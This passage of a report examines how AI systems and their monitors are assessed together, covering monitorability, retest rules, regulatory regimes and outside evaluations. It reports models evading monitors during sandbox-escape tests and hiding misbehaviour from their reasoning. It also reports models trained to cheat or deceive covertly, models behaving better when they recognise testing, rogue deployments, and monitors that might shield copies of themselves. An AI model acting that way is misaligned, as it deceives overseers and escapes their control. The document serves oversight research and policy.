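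The latest models fit this prediction. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), although it still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative.

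AISI tests models before release, and Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

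In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards.

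These tests measure what models can do when told to evade a monitor or leave something out of their reasoning. They don't measure how often models do so in ordinary use, and models may remain easy to monitor by default for some time. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still finds monitors useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own. A monitor's old miss rate therefore probably understates how often it will miss problems in a new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

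### Training reasoning to be more informative

Developers may be able to counter the trend. Anwar and colleagues devised a form of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The model answers the same prompt several times, which produces several pairs of reasoning and output. For each pair,

reward = [log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of the output given each of the sampled reasonings)] / length of the output.

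If an answer is equally likely after all of the sampled reasonings, the reward is zero, because the reasoning gives no information about the answer. If the answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 40% on average across the samples, the reward is positive. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

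The method worked well on the two models that had learned concealment. The last column shows the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's miss rate.

| Model | Training | Misbehaves | Monitor catches | Misbehaves undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programmer | Before | 86% | 1% | 85% |
| | After | 27% | 37% | 17% |
| Dishonest customer support | Before | 56% | 40% | 34% |
| | After | 25% | 93% | 2% |

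For the programmer, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor then caught only 4% of the cheating, so length does not explain the gain. The method also helped with three models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. A monitor's accuracy at predicting whether their answers would be safe, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points.

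This is good evidence that developers can influence monitorability, but it doesn't yet offset AISI's results, because the monitor still missed most of the programmer's cheating. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive more training and deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning. The repair changes the primary system's behaviour as well as its reasoning, so it requires the same retest as any other training.

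### Which changes need a retest

Terrosi and colleagues would reassess the whole arrangement after every change to the learned component. This may be impossible for a supplier that updates an agent every few weeks. A less demanding approach is to run a partial retest after smaller changes, then a full one if the results look different.

In a full joint retest, the assessor collects failures from the new primary system, tests the monitor on them and recalculates how often both fail. A partial retest uses a smaller sample of new failures or, if only the monitor has changed, the failures already stored.

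| Change | Retest | What it should include |
|---|---|---|
| New base model or architecture for the primary system | Full | New failures of every important kind |
| Reinforcement learning, or training that shortens or restyles reasoning | Full | A comparison of monitors with and without access to the reasoning |
| Training or selection that used the monitor's verdicts | Full | Failures found without that monitor |
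| New tools, permissions or uses for the primary system | Full | Failures that were not possible before |
| Light fine-tuning or new instructions for the primary system | Partial | A sample of new failures, sorted by kind |
| New version, threshold or instructions for the monitor | Partial | Stored failures, ordinary cases and some live runs |
| New information for the monitor, or the loss of some | Partial | Stored failures with the new inputs, and cases where an input is wrong |
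| New version of the explained model or of the explainer | Partial | Known causes planted in the current model |
| Change that provably leaves every output the same | None | A record of the proof |

The main weakness of a partial retest is that its sample is large enough to rule out a large fall in coverage but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76% to 57%, as in the driving study, the assessor needs about 100 failures from each version. Detecting a fall from 76% to 71% takes about 1,200 from each.

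Small losses can also add up. If the supplier compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a loss of one percentage point in coverage each time, coverage can fall by ten points over ten updates. The assessor should compare every new pair with the pair originally certified.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

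Suppose an X-ray model is paired with a monitor that sends doubtful images to a radiologist. A plan written for the model alone might permit any retrained version that misses fewer cases of pneumonia. The stage 5 controller in the driving study would have met the equivalent condition. A plan for the pair needs limits on how many cases both the model and the monitor miss and how many images the monitor sends to the radiologist unnecessarily. It should also specify how many new failures to test on, because a better model produces fewer of them and the manufacturer may be tempted to test on only a few.

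For language models, the plan could include measuring monitorability regularly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers routinely publish a small set of indicators so that independent evaluators can follow the trend. One possible indicator is the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning. The plan could require a full retest if an indicator moves beyond a stated limit.

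Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries 20, each on fresh cases, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should either limit the number of attempts or set a stricter pass mark for later ones and require the manufacturer to report them all. It should also forbid training on the test cases or the monitor's verdicts about them.

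Finally, the plan has to cover restoring an earlier version. Suppose a manufacturer updates the model and the monitor together, discovers a fault in the new model and restores the old one. The device now combines an old model with a new monitor, a pair that perhaps nobody has tested. The manufacturer should either restore both parts or test the mixed pair in advance.

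## What existing laws and standards take as the unit

An assessor certifying a system together with its monitor usually has to work within rules that already define what a certificate covers. Under most of these rules, the certificate covers a whole product, and a monitor counts as one of its parts. Few of them require anyone to measure how often the parts fail together, although covering the whole product looks like composite assessment.

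### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, concern *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or diagnose patients. The *provider*, the company that sells the system under its own name, must show that the whole system meets requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Providers can often assess this themselves. If the AI is in a product that already needs an outside assessor, as many medical devices do, the AI requirements become part of the product's assessment.

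Article 15 of the Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. A monitor or explainer that the provider builds in for these purposes is part of the system under assessment. But neither article explicitly requires the provider to test whether the explainer is faithful, or to measure how often the monitor misses that system's failures.

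The Act also regulates AI that serves as a *safety component* of a larger product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used only for convenience or user assistance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because the provider states the intended purpose, suppliers could describe the same heat map as either a convenience or a safeguard. The exception for dangerous failures limits this choice, since a misleading map could endanger patients whatever the supplier calls it.

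The Omnibus may help integrators whose suppliers won't disclose how a model works, a problem interviewees described to Heyn and colleagues. The provider of a high-risk system already needed a written agreement with the supplier of any model or tool in it, specifying what information and technical access the supplier would give. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model, so a company that uses a freely licensed classifier in its system may have to rely on what the classifier's developer has published.

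One provision covers a system together with its safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under the Omnibus, safeguards such as refusal training and content classifiers should work in the specific case, including against foreseeable attempts to get round them. A classifier's score on a public benchmark could not establish that. Authorities enforce the provision as a prohibition, and it does not produce a certificate.

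The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on sale by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new monitor counts as such a change. If it does, some suppliers will have a reason to keep an old one.

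### Machinery

Learned safety components in machines, such as a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near, fall mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and manufacturers must have an outside body assess any product in that part of the list. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale.

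The list also includes machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems". Suppose one learned model moves a robot arm and another stops the arm when it sees a person. The outside body has to examine the second model, which performs the safety function, but not necessarily the first. The driving study by Terrosi and colleagues shows how such separate assessment can go wrong. If the manufacturer retrains the first model to move the arm faster, the second may no longer stop the arm in time. The manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the complete machine, but the outside body need not check that assessment.

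The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime and obliges the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should therefore not need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. The Commission could use these requirements to make the outside body test the monitor together with the controller it will oversee.

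### Aircraft

Aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. A committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for learned components within this approval system. The two bodies' presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more models, with the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A developer could therefore put a runway detector and its learned monitor in one constituent or in two.

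The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not learn in service, and it leaves out human factors and information security. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C. Aviation engineers assign these levels according to the harm a failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in mid-2027.

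A learned component limited to level C might still contribute to a more critical function. Under ARP4754, the existing standard for aircraft systems, if a function's failure would be catastrophic, one part of it can have level C as long as another, independent part has level A. In principle, a learned runway detector at level C could work with a conventional level A monitor that independently catches its errors. Under the draft, a learned monitor could not be the level A part.

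The engineers must justify the claim of independence, and aviation has established methods for finding causes that could disable both parts, such as a shared power supply or the same mistaken requirement. These methods do not measure how often fog causes a camera model and a monitor using the same camera to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even parts built by isolated teams tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

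The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has draft guidance for AI that assists or works with people, with separate sections on trustworthiness analysis, assurance, human factors and risk mitigation. It covers explanations for engineers and investigators under assurance, and explanations for the people operating the system under human factors.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean, examines a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. It treats a check that inputs resemble those expected during development as "an essential prerequisite" for any guarantee about performance on new data. The monitor that performs this check is therefore part of the argument for the network. The check is not enough by itself, since Guérin and colleagues found that networks also make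 errors on familiar images.

EASA has not finished the rules that would turn this work into requirements. It published a first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular domains.

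### Does an explainer need qualification as a tool?

Aviation has a well-developed rule for tools that developers use but never install on the aircraft. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must *qualify* a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool is to show that it can be trusted for that particular use. The companion standard DO-330 sets out how. The rigour depends on the level of the software and on what could go wrong:

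- A code generator could put an error into the aircraft's software. This calls for the most rigorous qualification.
- A checking tool could miss an error, and the developer may also use its result to justify skipping other work.
- A checking tool could miss an error, but the developer uses it only for the check that it automates.

Anthropic's prose explainer would not have needed qualification when it led researchers to malformed training examples, because the researchers read the examples themselves. A heat-map tool would need qualification if the supplier of a runway detector used it to argue that the network responds only to runway markings, and therefore skipped required tests with misleading roads and rivers. As a checking tool whose result justifies skipping other work, it would need the lowest of the five qualification levels for level C software. Qualification at that level mainly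 means writing down what the tool must do in this use and testing that it does so.

Even this would be difficult, because the requirement would be something like "the tool reveals any feature outside the runway that affects the network's answer", and nobody has a complete list of such features for a real network. The supplier would have to rely on planted causes and on effects confirmed by experiment.

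The rule also has a gap, because it applies only when a tool replaces a required process, and DO-178C does not require anyone to explain a neural network. A supplier who runs every required test and then adds heat maps to the safety case has not replaced a required process, so the rule would not apply even if the maps persuaded the assessor. But the rule is meant to prevent reliance on unverified tools, which suggests that the explainer should be qualified anyway. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a separate workstream on AI-based tools alongside EASA's rulemaking, which gives EASA an opportunity to close the gap.

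ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach. Engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification. They are unlikely to notice when an explainer misses a fault, because a clean result gives them no reason to look further.

### Road vehicles and functional safety

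ISO 26262 applies to an *item*, a system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function, such as automatic emergency braking. A camera model and its monitor are both elements of the item. Authorities approve vehicle types, and manufacturers use the standard to support their safety cases, sometimes with a voluntary certificate.

This standard has the most direct requirement to look for joint failures. When a safety argument relies on two elements being independent, engineers must do a *dependent-failure analysis*, which covers two kinds of failure. In a *cascading failure*, one element makes another fail, for example when a camera model uses up the memory its monitor needs. In a *common-cause failure*, one event makes both fail, for example when dirt covers a lens they share.

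Engineers look for anything that could link the elements, such as shared hardware, shared inputs or parts of the same type. They judge whether each link could plausibly make both elements fail. If it could, they remove the link or reduce its effect, then check that this worked. The analysis matters most when a manufacturer splits a demanding requirement between two independent elements, so that each can meet a lower integrity level, such as ASIL B, in place of one element that meets ASIL D, the highest.

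For a learned pair, an analysis of this kind would quickly identify a shared camera or base model. But it is largely qualitative, and engineers can complete it without estimating how strongly the pair's errors are correlated. They could also easily overlook the shared causes that are hardest to see, such as a kind of pedestrian that is rare in both training sets.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 developed, does offer a number. Its *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to both components. If each fails with probability *p*, then

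joint failure rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, both fail about 51 times in a million, compared with once if they were independent. For rare failures, β is almost the same as the error correlation *r*. Setting *r* to 0.05 in the earlier formula for joint failures also gives 51 in a million.

Engineers estimate β at between 0.5% and 10%, using a scoring table that covers factors such as physical separation and differences in design. The table is for random hardware breakdowns, and using it for learned models could be badly misleading. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.28 between probes on different models. If two models are each wrong on 5% of cases, both would be wrong on 0.7% of cases with a β of 10%, but on 1.6% with a correlation of 0.28.

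ISO 26262 mainly covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when a system works as its developers built it, such as a camera model missing a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in vehicles and calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, which can contain several models as well as ordinary software. A manufacturer can include the monitor in that system. If it doesn't, engineers have to use the assurance argument for the vehicle to address cases where the AI system and the monitor fail together.

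For other industries, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, in January 2024. It classifies AI by its use, much as the four roles described earlier do. Its groups are AI inside a safety-related system, AI used only to develop such a system, and AI that can affect a safety function only indirectly. A learned guard would be in the first group and a debugging explainer in the second. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

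### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA can review part of a product. Its non-binding guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product. Software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions, and perhaps only the analysis needs FDA review before sale. The decision then applies only to the analysis, but reviewers may consider how storage and transfer affect it.

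The manufacturer first asks whether another function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, for example because the two share code or memory, or because one supplies data for an important calculation in the other. If it does, the manufacturer asks whether the effect could increase risk or worsen performance, and if so documents it for the FDA. The guidance recommends keeping functions as separate as possible, which makes each easier to review.

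A learned monitor for an X-ray model might need review as a medical device function. If it does not, the manufacturer still has to disclose it to the FDA when relying on it for safety. Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to document and address a possible increase in risk, and one example given is a function that serves as a "risk control measure" for the reviewed function.

A manufacturer that wants credit for the benefits of another function must confirm that the reviewed function would be no worse off if the other one failed. Suppose an X-ray model misses 10% of pneumonia cases and its monitor sends half of those to a radiologist. If the monitor stops working, the miss rate returns to 10%, which is no worse than the model alone. This check does not show whether a working monitor catches half of the misses. To support that figure, the manufacturer needs to test the monitor on the model's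 own misses, which the guidance does not specifically require. The FDA's separate arrangements for approving changes in advance have the same weakness if the plan covers only the model.

### Composite evaluation of smart cards

The clearest precedent for certifying two separately made parts together comes from *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) explains that smart cards needed special treatment early on because they combine a hardware chip with software. One company may make the chip and dozens of others may write software for it. Evaluating the chip from scratch for every card would waste a great deal of work, but a card can be insecure even when its chip and software are each good.

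Suppose an attacker fires a laser at the chip as the software checks a PIN, and the chip skips the check. The chip's sensors detect most such pulses, and under its user guidance, developers should run important checks twice in case one gets through. Software that checks the PIN only once may pass ordinary tests, and the chip may deserve its certificate because its guidance was correct, but the attacker still gets in when that software runs on that chip.

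The current rules are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), which European certification bodies use alongside the standard. The rules call the chip the *base component* and the software the *dependent component*.

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip, and a certification body certifies it. The laboratory also writes a special report for later evaluators. The Joint Interpretation Library's *ETR for composite evaluation*, a template for this report, has sections for attack scenarios, observations and recommendations.

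2. The software developer receives the chip's security claims, user guidance and certification report, and writes software that follows the guidance. The developer does not receive the special report, which may contain the chip maker's trade secrets.

3. The laboratory evaluating the card does receive the special report. For smart cards, it can also ask for *open samples*, chips on which it can run its own test programs.

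4. This laboratory checks that the security claims for the card and the chip are compatible, that the software follows the chip's guidance, and that the developer has combined the right versions. It then tests the finished card and looks for attacks on the combination.

5. A certification body reviews the results and certifies the card. Its report identifies the exact version and date of the chip report that the evaluation reused.

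The evaluators reuse the detailed study of the chip, including attacks on its hardware, and run new tests on whatever depends on the combination. In the PIN example, the card's evaluators would learn from the chip report that some pulses get through, so they would know to fire a laser during the PIN check.

The reused evidence expires 18 months after the chip report, and the card's laboratory must submit its full results, including its attempted attacks, before then. In a chain of evaluations, the 18 months run from the oldest report. For example, if a chip report dates from January 2025 and an operating system built on the chip gets its own report in January 2026, the evaluators of a payment program for that operating system have until July 2026. If a major new attack appears sooner, the certification body can require a fresh assessment of the chip.

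SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), a template from European certification bodies, requires a laboratory that finds a weakness in a chip while evaluating a card that contains it to tell the body that certified the chip. An evaluation done for one customer can therefore protect everyone else who uses the chip.

Common Criteria has a second method, for *composed* products, which relies more on existing evaluations of the parts. The Joint Interpretation Library considers this method unsuitable for ordinary smart cards. It can support claims only against attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, whereas composite evaluation can support them against the strongest class of attacker. Security evaluators thus accept less testing of the whole only when the claim is weaker, which would be a sensible rule for AI systems too.

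### What carries over to learned models

The idea of assembling certificates has spread beyond smart cards. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO, 2022) argues that cloud systems and even cars are now so complex that they can be certified as a whole only by assembling certified components.

The method would suit a safety classifier meant for many products, such as one that detects child sexual abuse material. A laboratory with legal access to the test images could evaluate the classifier once and report its misses for each kind of image, the attacks it withstood and the thresholds tested. Laboratories assessing individual websites could reuse that report without handling illegal images. They would then measure false alarms on the site's traffic and check that reviewers act on the flags.

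Suppliers also have an established way to get a pair assessed while keeping a model's internals confidential, because the special report goes to the laboratory and not to the customer.

The analogy is weaker where the evidence for one component depends on the other. A chip maker can write "run important checks twice", and a laboratory can verify that the software does so. The maker of a learned monitor can state which failures it tested, but no instruction can make the monitor's miss rate hold for an agent that fails differently. The second laboratory therefore has to collect the agent's own failures, which is often the most expensive part.

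Smart-card evaluators also look for any practical attack, and one success can fail the product. A learned monitor can be useful even if it misses some failures, but it would not pass such a test. Its assessors have to estimate its miss rate instead, which takes many more test cases than finding one attack.

The rule that the chip should have at least as high a level of assurance as the card is also difficult to apply to monitors. It makes sense when the software relies on the chip for its security. But a supplier often adds a monitor because the primary system is not safe enough alone, and the pair can be safer than either part. The assessor should judge the monitor by how much it reduces harm when paired with the primary system, rather than require it to meet the pair's target alone.

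Finally, chips change slowly. An 18-month limit would be far too long for a language-model agent that its developer replaces every few weeks, often together with its monitor's model. A report on learned components would need to expire after a fixed time, or sooner if the agent or the monitor's model changes in a way that calls for a retest.

### The regimes compared

The table shows how each regime would treat a learned monitor and an explainer.

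| Regime | What gets assessed | Learned monitor | Explainer | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The high-risk AI system | Part of the system; may be a safety component | Part of the system if built in for human oversight | No explicit duty to measure it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine, or a safety component sold separately | A safety component that may need outside assessment | Covered if it has a safety function | Part of the manufacturer's general risk assessment |
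| Aviation | The aircraft or equipment | Part of a machine learning constituent, or a separate one | A tool needing qualification if it replaces a required check | Analysed where the design relies on independence |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | A function of the vehicle | An element of that function | A development tool, or an element if installed | Causes analysed where independence matters; no measured rate required |
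| US medical devices | The functions under review | A function under review, or one that affects it | The same | Considered through hazard analysis |
| Common Criteria | The finished product, with evidence about its base component | No specific rule | No specific rule | Evaluators attack the combination |

The largest gap is in the last column. ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for shared causes, and Common Criteria requires tests of the combination, but neither requires measuring the monitor's miss rate on the primary system's own failures. A supplier could follow ISO 26262's dependent-failure analysis and still multiply two error rates from unrelated tests. Standards bodies could fix this without a new kind of certificate by requiring suppliers to measure how often the system and monitor fail together whenever a safety argument relies on a learned monitor.

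Existing rules can also miss an explainer that only adds a persuasive picture to a safety case. Most regimes provide for explainers that operators see, and aviation and road vehicles have rules for tools that replace a check, but such an explainer may be neither. A simple remedy would be to apply tool qualification to any learned tool whose output supports a safety claim, whether or not it replaces a required test.

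The rules also barely apply to the systems that depend most on learned monitors. A programming agent that can delete a company's files is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the rules for machines, aircraft parts and medical devices don't cover it. Its developer can decide how to test the agent and its monitor, and whether anyone else checks the results.

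## How outside evaluators assess AI developers' models and monitors

No outside body certifies the most capable language models or their monitors. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators examine their monitoring from inside the companies. These evaluators can study a monitor together with the agents it watches, which few of the rules for ordinary products require.

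### What developers put into use

A commercial chatbot combines a model with several safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Evaluators who test Fable 5 alone can measure how that model responds to every request, but to assess the deployed system they also have to test where the safeguards send each request and how the weaker model answers.

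The two tests can give very different results. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a hypothetical product of this kind. The stronger model, tested alone, gives dangerous help with 200 of them. In the product, a classifier sends 900 of the requests to the weaker model, which gives dangerous help with 10, and the other 100 to the stronger model. If those 100 were a random sample of the requests, the stronger model would give dangerous help with 20, for a total of 30. But requests disguised well enough to fool the classifier may also fool the stronger model. If it gives dangerous help with 60 of the 100, the total is 70, and separate tests of the three components would not reveal the increase.

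Rerouting also affects legitimate users, because a false alarm sends their request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The stronger model's benchmark scores therefore overstate the quality of the answers these users get.

Testing a model without its safeguards is useful because it estimates the harm possible if they all fail. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have tested such models. Some safeguards act only after the model has answered. For example, Claude's self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, can help Anthropic find a user who misuses Claude, but it can't stop the answer it flags.

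Developers also run agents internally to write code, conduct experiments and help train other models. These agents may have fewer restrictions than public products, and some can access production code or model weights. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual oversight. A monitor reads a transcript of what the agent has already done and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers decide how to respond. Unlike Claude Code's permission monitor, this monitor can't block a command before it runs.

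### Testing the model and testing the pair

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models without the developers' monitors, shortly before release. In September 2026, for instance, Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six constructed environments. Apollo could see the model's written reasoning on two of those days. Such a test can reveal a dangerous tendency in the model, but not whether OpenAI's monitors would detect the model acting on it.

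Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding outside evaluators within AI companies. Some of the most severe risks arise inside the company long before release, and many depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but was much more likely to mention that it was being tested, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real.

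METR has tested whether a monitor model can detect an AI agent attempting a second, unrequested task while working on an ordinary one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), detection depended on how capable the agent and monitor were relative to each other. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to the agent's reasoning raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. METR (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

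METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses evidence about both models and safeguards to assess the risk of *rogue deployments*, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR considers whether a developer's agents have the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed given the company's safeguards. Opportunity depends on both the agent and the monitoring, so METR is in effect assessing them together. However, its conclusion is a reasoned judgement, and METR did not measure how often the two fail together.

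### Apollo's claims about monitoring

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with access to a developer's internal work try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this approach to monitoring and listed six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

*Coverage* is the claim that monitors operate wherever the developer uses its models internally. Here the word means the share of deployments that have a monitor, not the probability that a monitor averts a failure.

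To check a claim that every agent deployment is monitored, an evaluator could compare a complete list of places where agents run with the monitors' records, and send harmless test activity through the live system to see whether it reaches the monitors. One unmonitored deployment would refute the claim. Most of this evidence concerns the monitoring system alone, but assessing it together with the agent matters if the agent's permissions would let it alter the monitoring.

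*Capability* is the claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. The most direct evidence would come from having the developer's current agents stage attempts with harmless goals while the monitors run as usual. Repeated misses would refute the claim. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. The claim applies to a specific monitor paired with a specific agent, since METR's experiments suggest that the same monitor could succeed with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one.

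*Trust* is the claim that the monitors are trusted, which in AI safety research usually means there is good reason to believe they won't deliberately let misconduct pass. An evaluator could first examine the monitor alone, testing its underlying model for deception. The evaluator could then show the monitor identical misconduct, labelled sometimes as the work of a copy of itself and sometimes as the work of an unrelated model. If the monitor reported the copy less often, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

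When a developer builds monitors from its own models, an agent and its monitor may use the same model. Evaluators then need to assess the two together, because evidence that the model is honest supports trust in both. If that evidence is wrong, both may fail at once, like two protection systems built to the same mistaken requirement.

The proposal also covers whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately. Evidence for this has to come from people and procedures, so an evaluator could trace past flags from detection to disclosure, or stage an incident and record who learned of it and when. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, which could limit the damage from an incident, so a developer could establish every monitoring claim and still not know how often its safeguards prevent harm.

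Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four companion claims about models that covertly subvert their developers' control:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Subversive reasoning would be detected.

Much of the evidence for the third claim has to come from monitors, even though the claim appears to be only about the model. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of detecting each attempt, it will miss all of three attempts one time in eight. The chance is higher if the attempts are similar and of a kind the monitor tends to miss. An absence of alarms therefore supports the third claim only to the extent that there is evidence the monitor can detect such attempts.

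### What GovAI wants developers to publish

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged *synthetic attacks*, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases. GovAI found no published information about offline monitoring from any other company.

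It recommends that developers:

1. report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

These figures would let readers follow a failure through the whole process:

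share of failures averted = share monitored × share of those sent to review × share of those escalated × share of those stopped in time.

If a company monitors 95% of its agents' dangerous actions, sends 80% of those to review, escalates 90% of the reviewed cases, and stops half of the escalated cases in time, it averts about 34% of the dangerous actions. Publishing only the 80% figure would make its safeguards look much more effective than they are.

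To supply the first term, the first recommendation must cover the share of dangerous actions monitored, which can differ from the share of outputs monitored. A company that monitors 99% of outputs monitors only 80% of dangerous actions if the other 1% of outputs contains a fifth of them. The later shares must be measured on failures like the agent's own, which is the purpose of the fifth recommendation. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes demonstrating this resemblance as a difficult, unsolved problem, so the product of the shares would remain uncertain even with full disclosure.

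### How GovAI would arrange an embedded assessment

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, identify seven design questions and recommend an answer to each:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models show behaviour such as deception |
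| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should the work last? | It should be continuous |
| When should evaluators look more closely? | After serious incidents and material changes |
| What terms should both sides agree beforehand? | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should evaluators publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
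| Who should deal with serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

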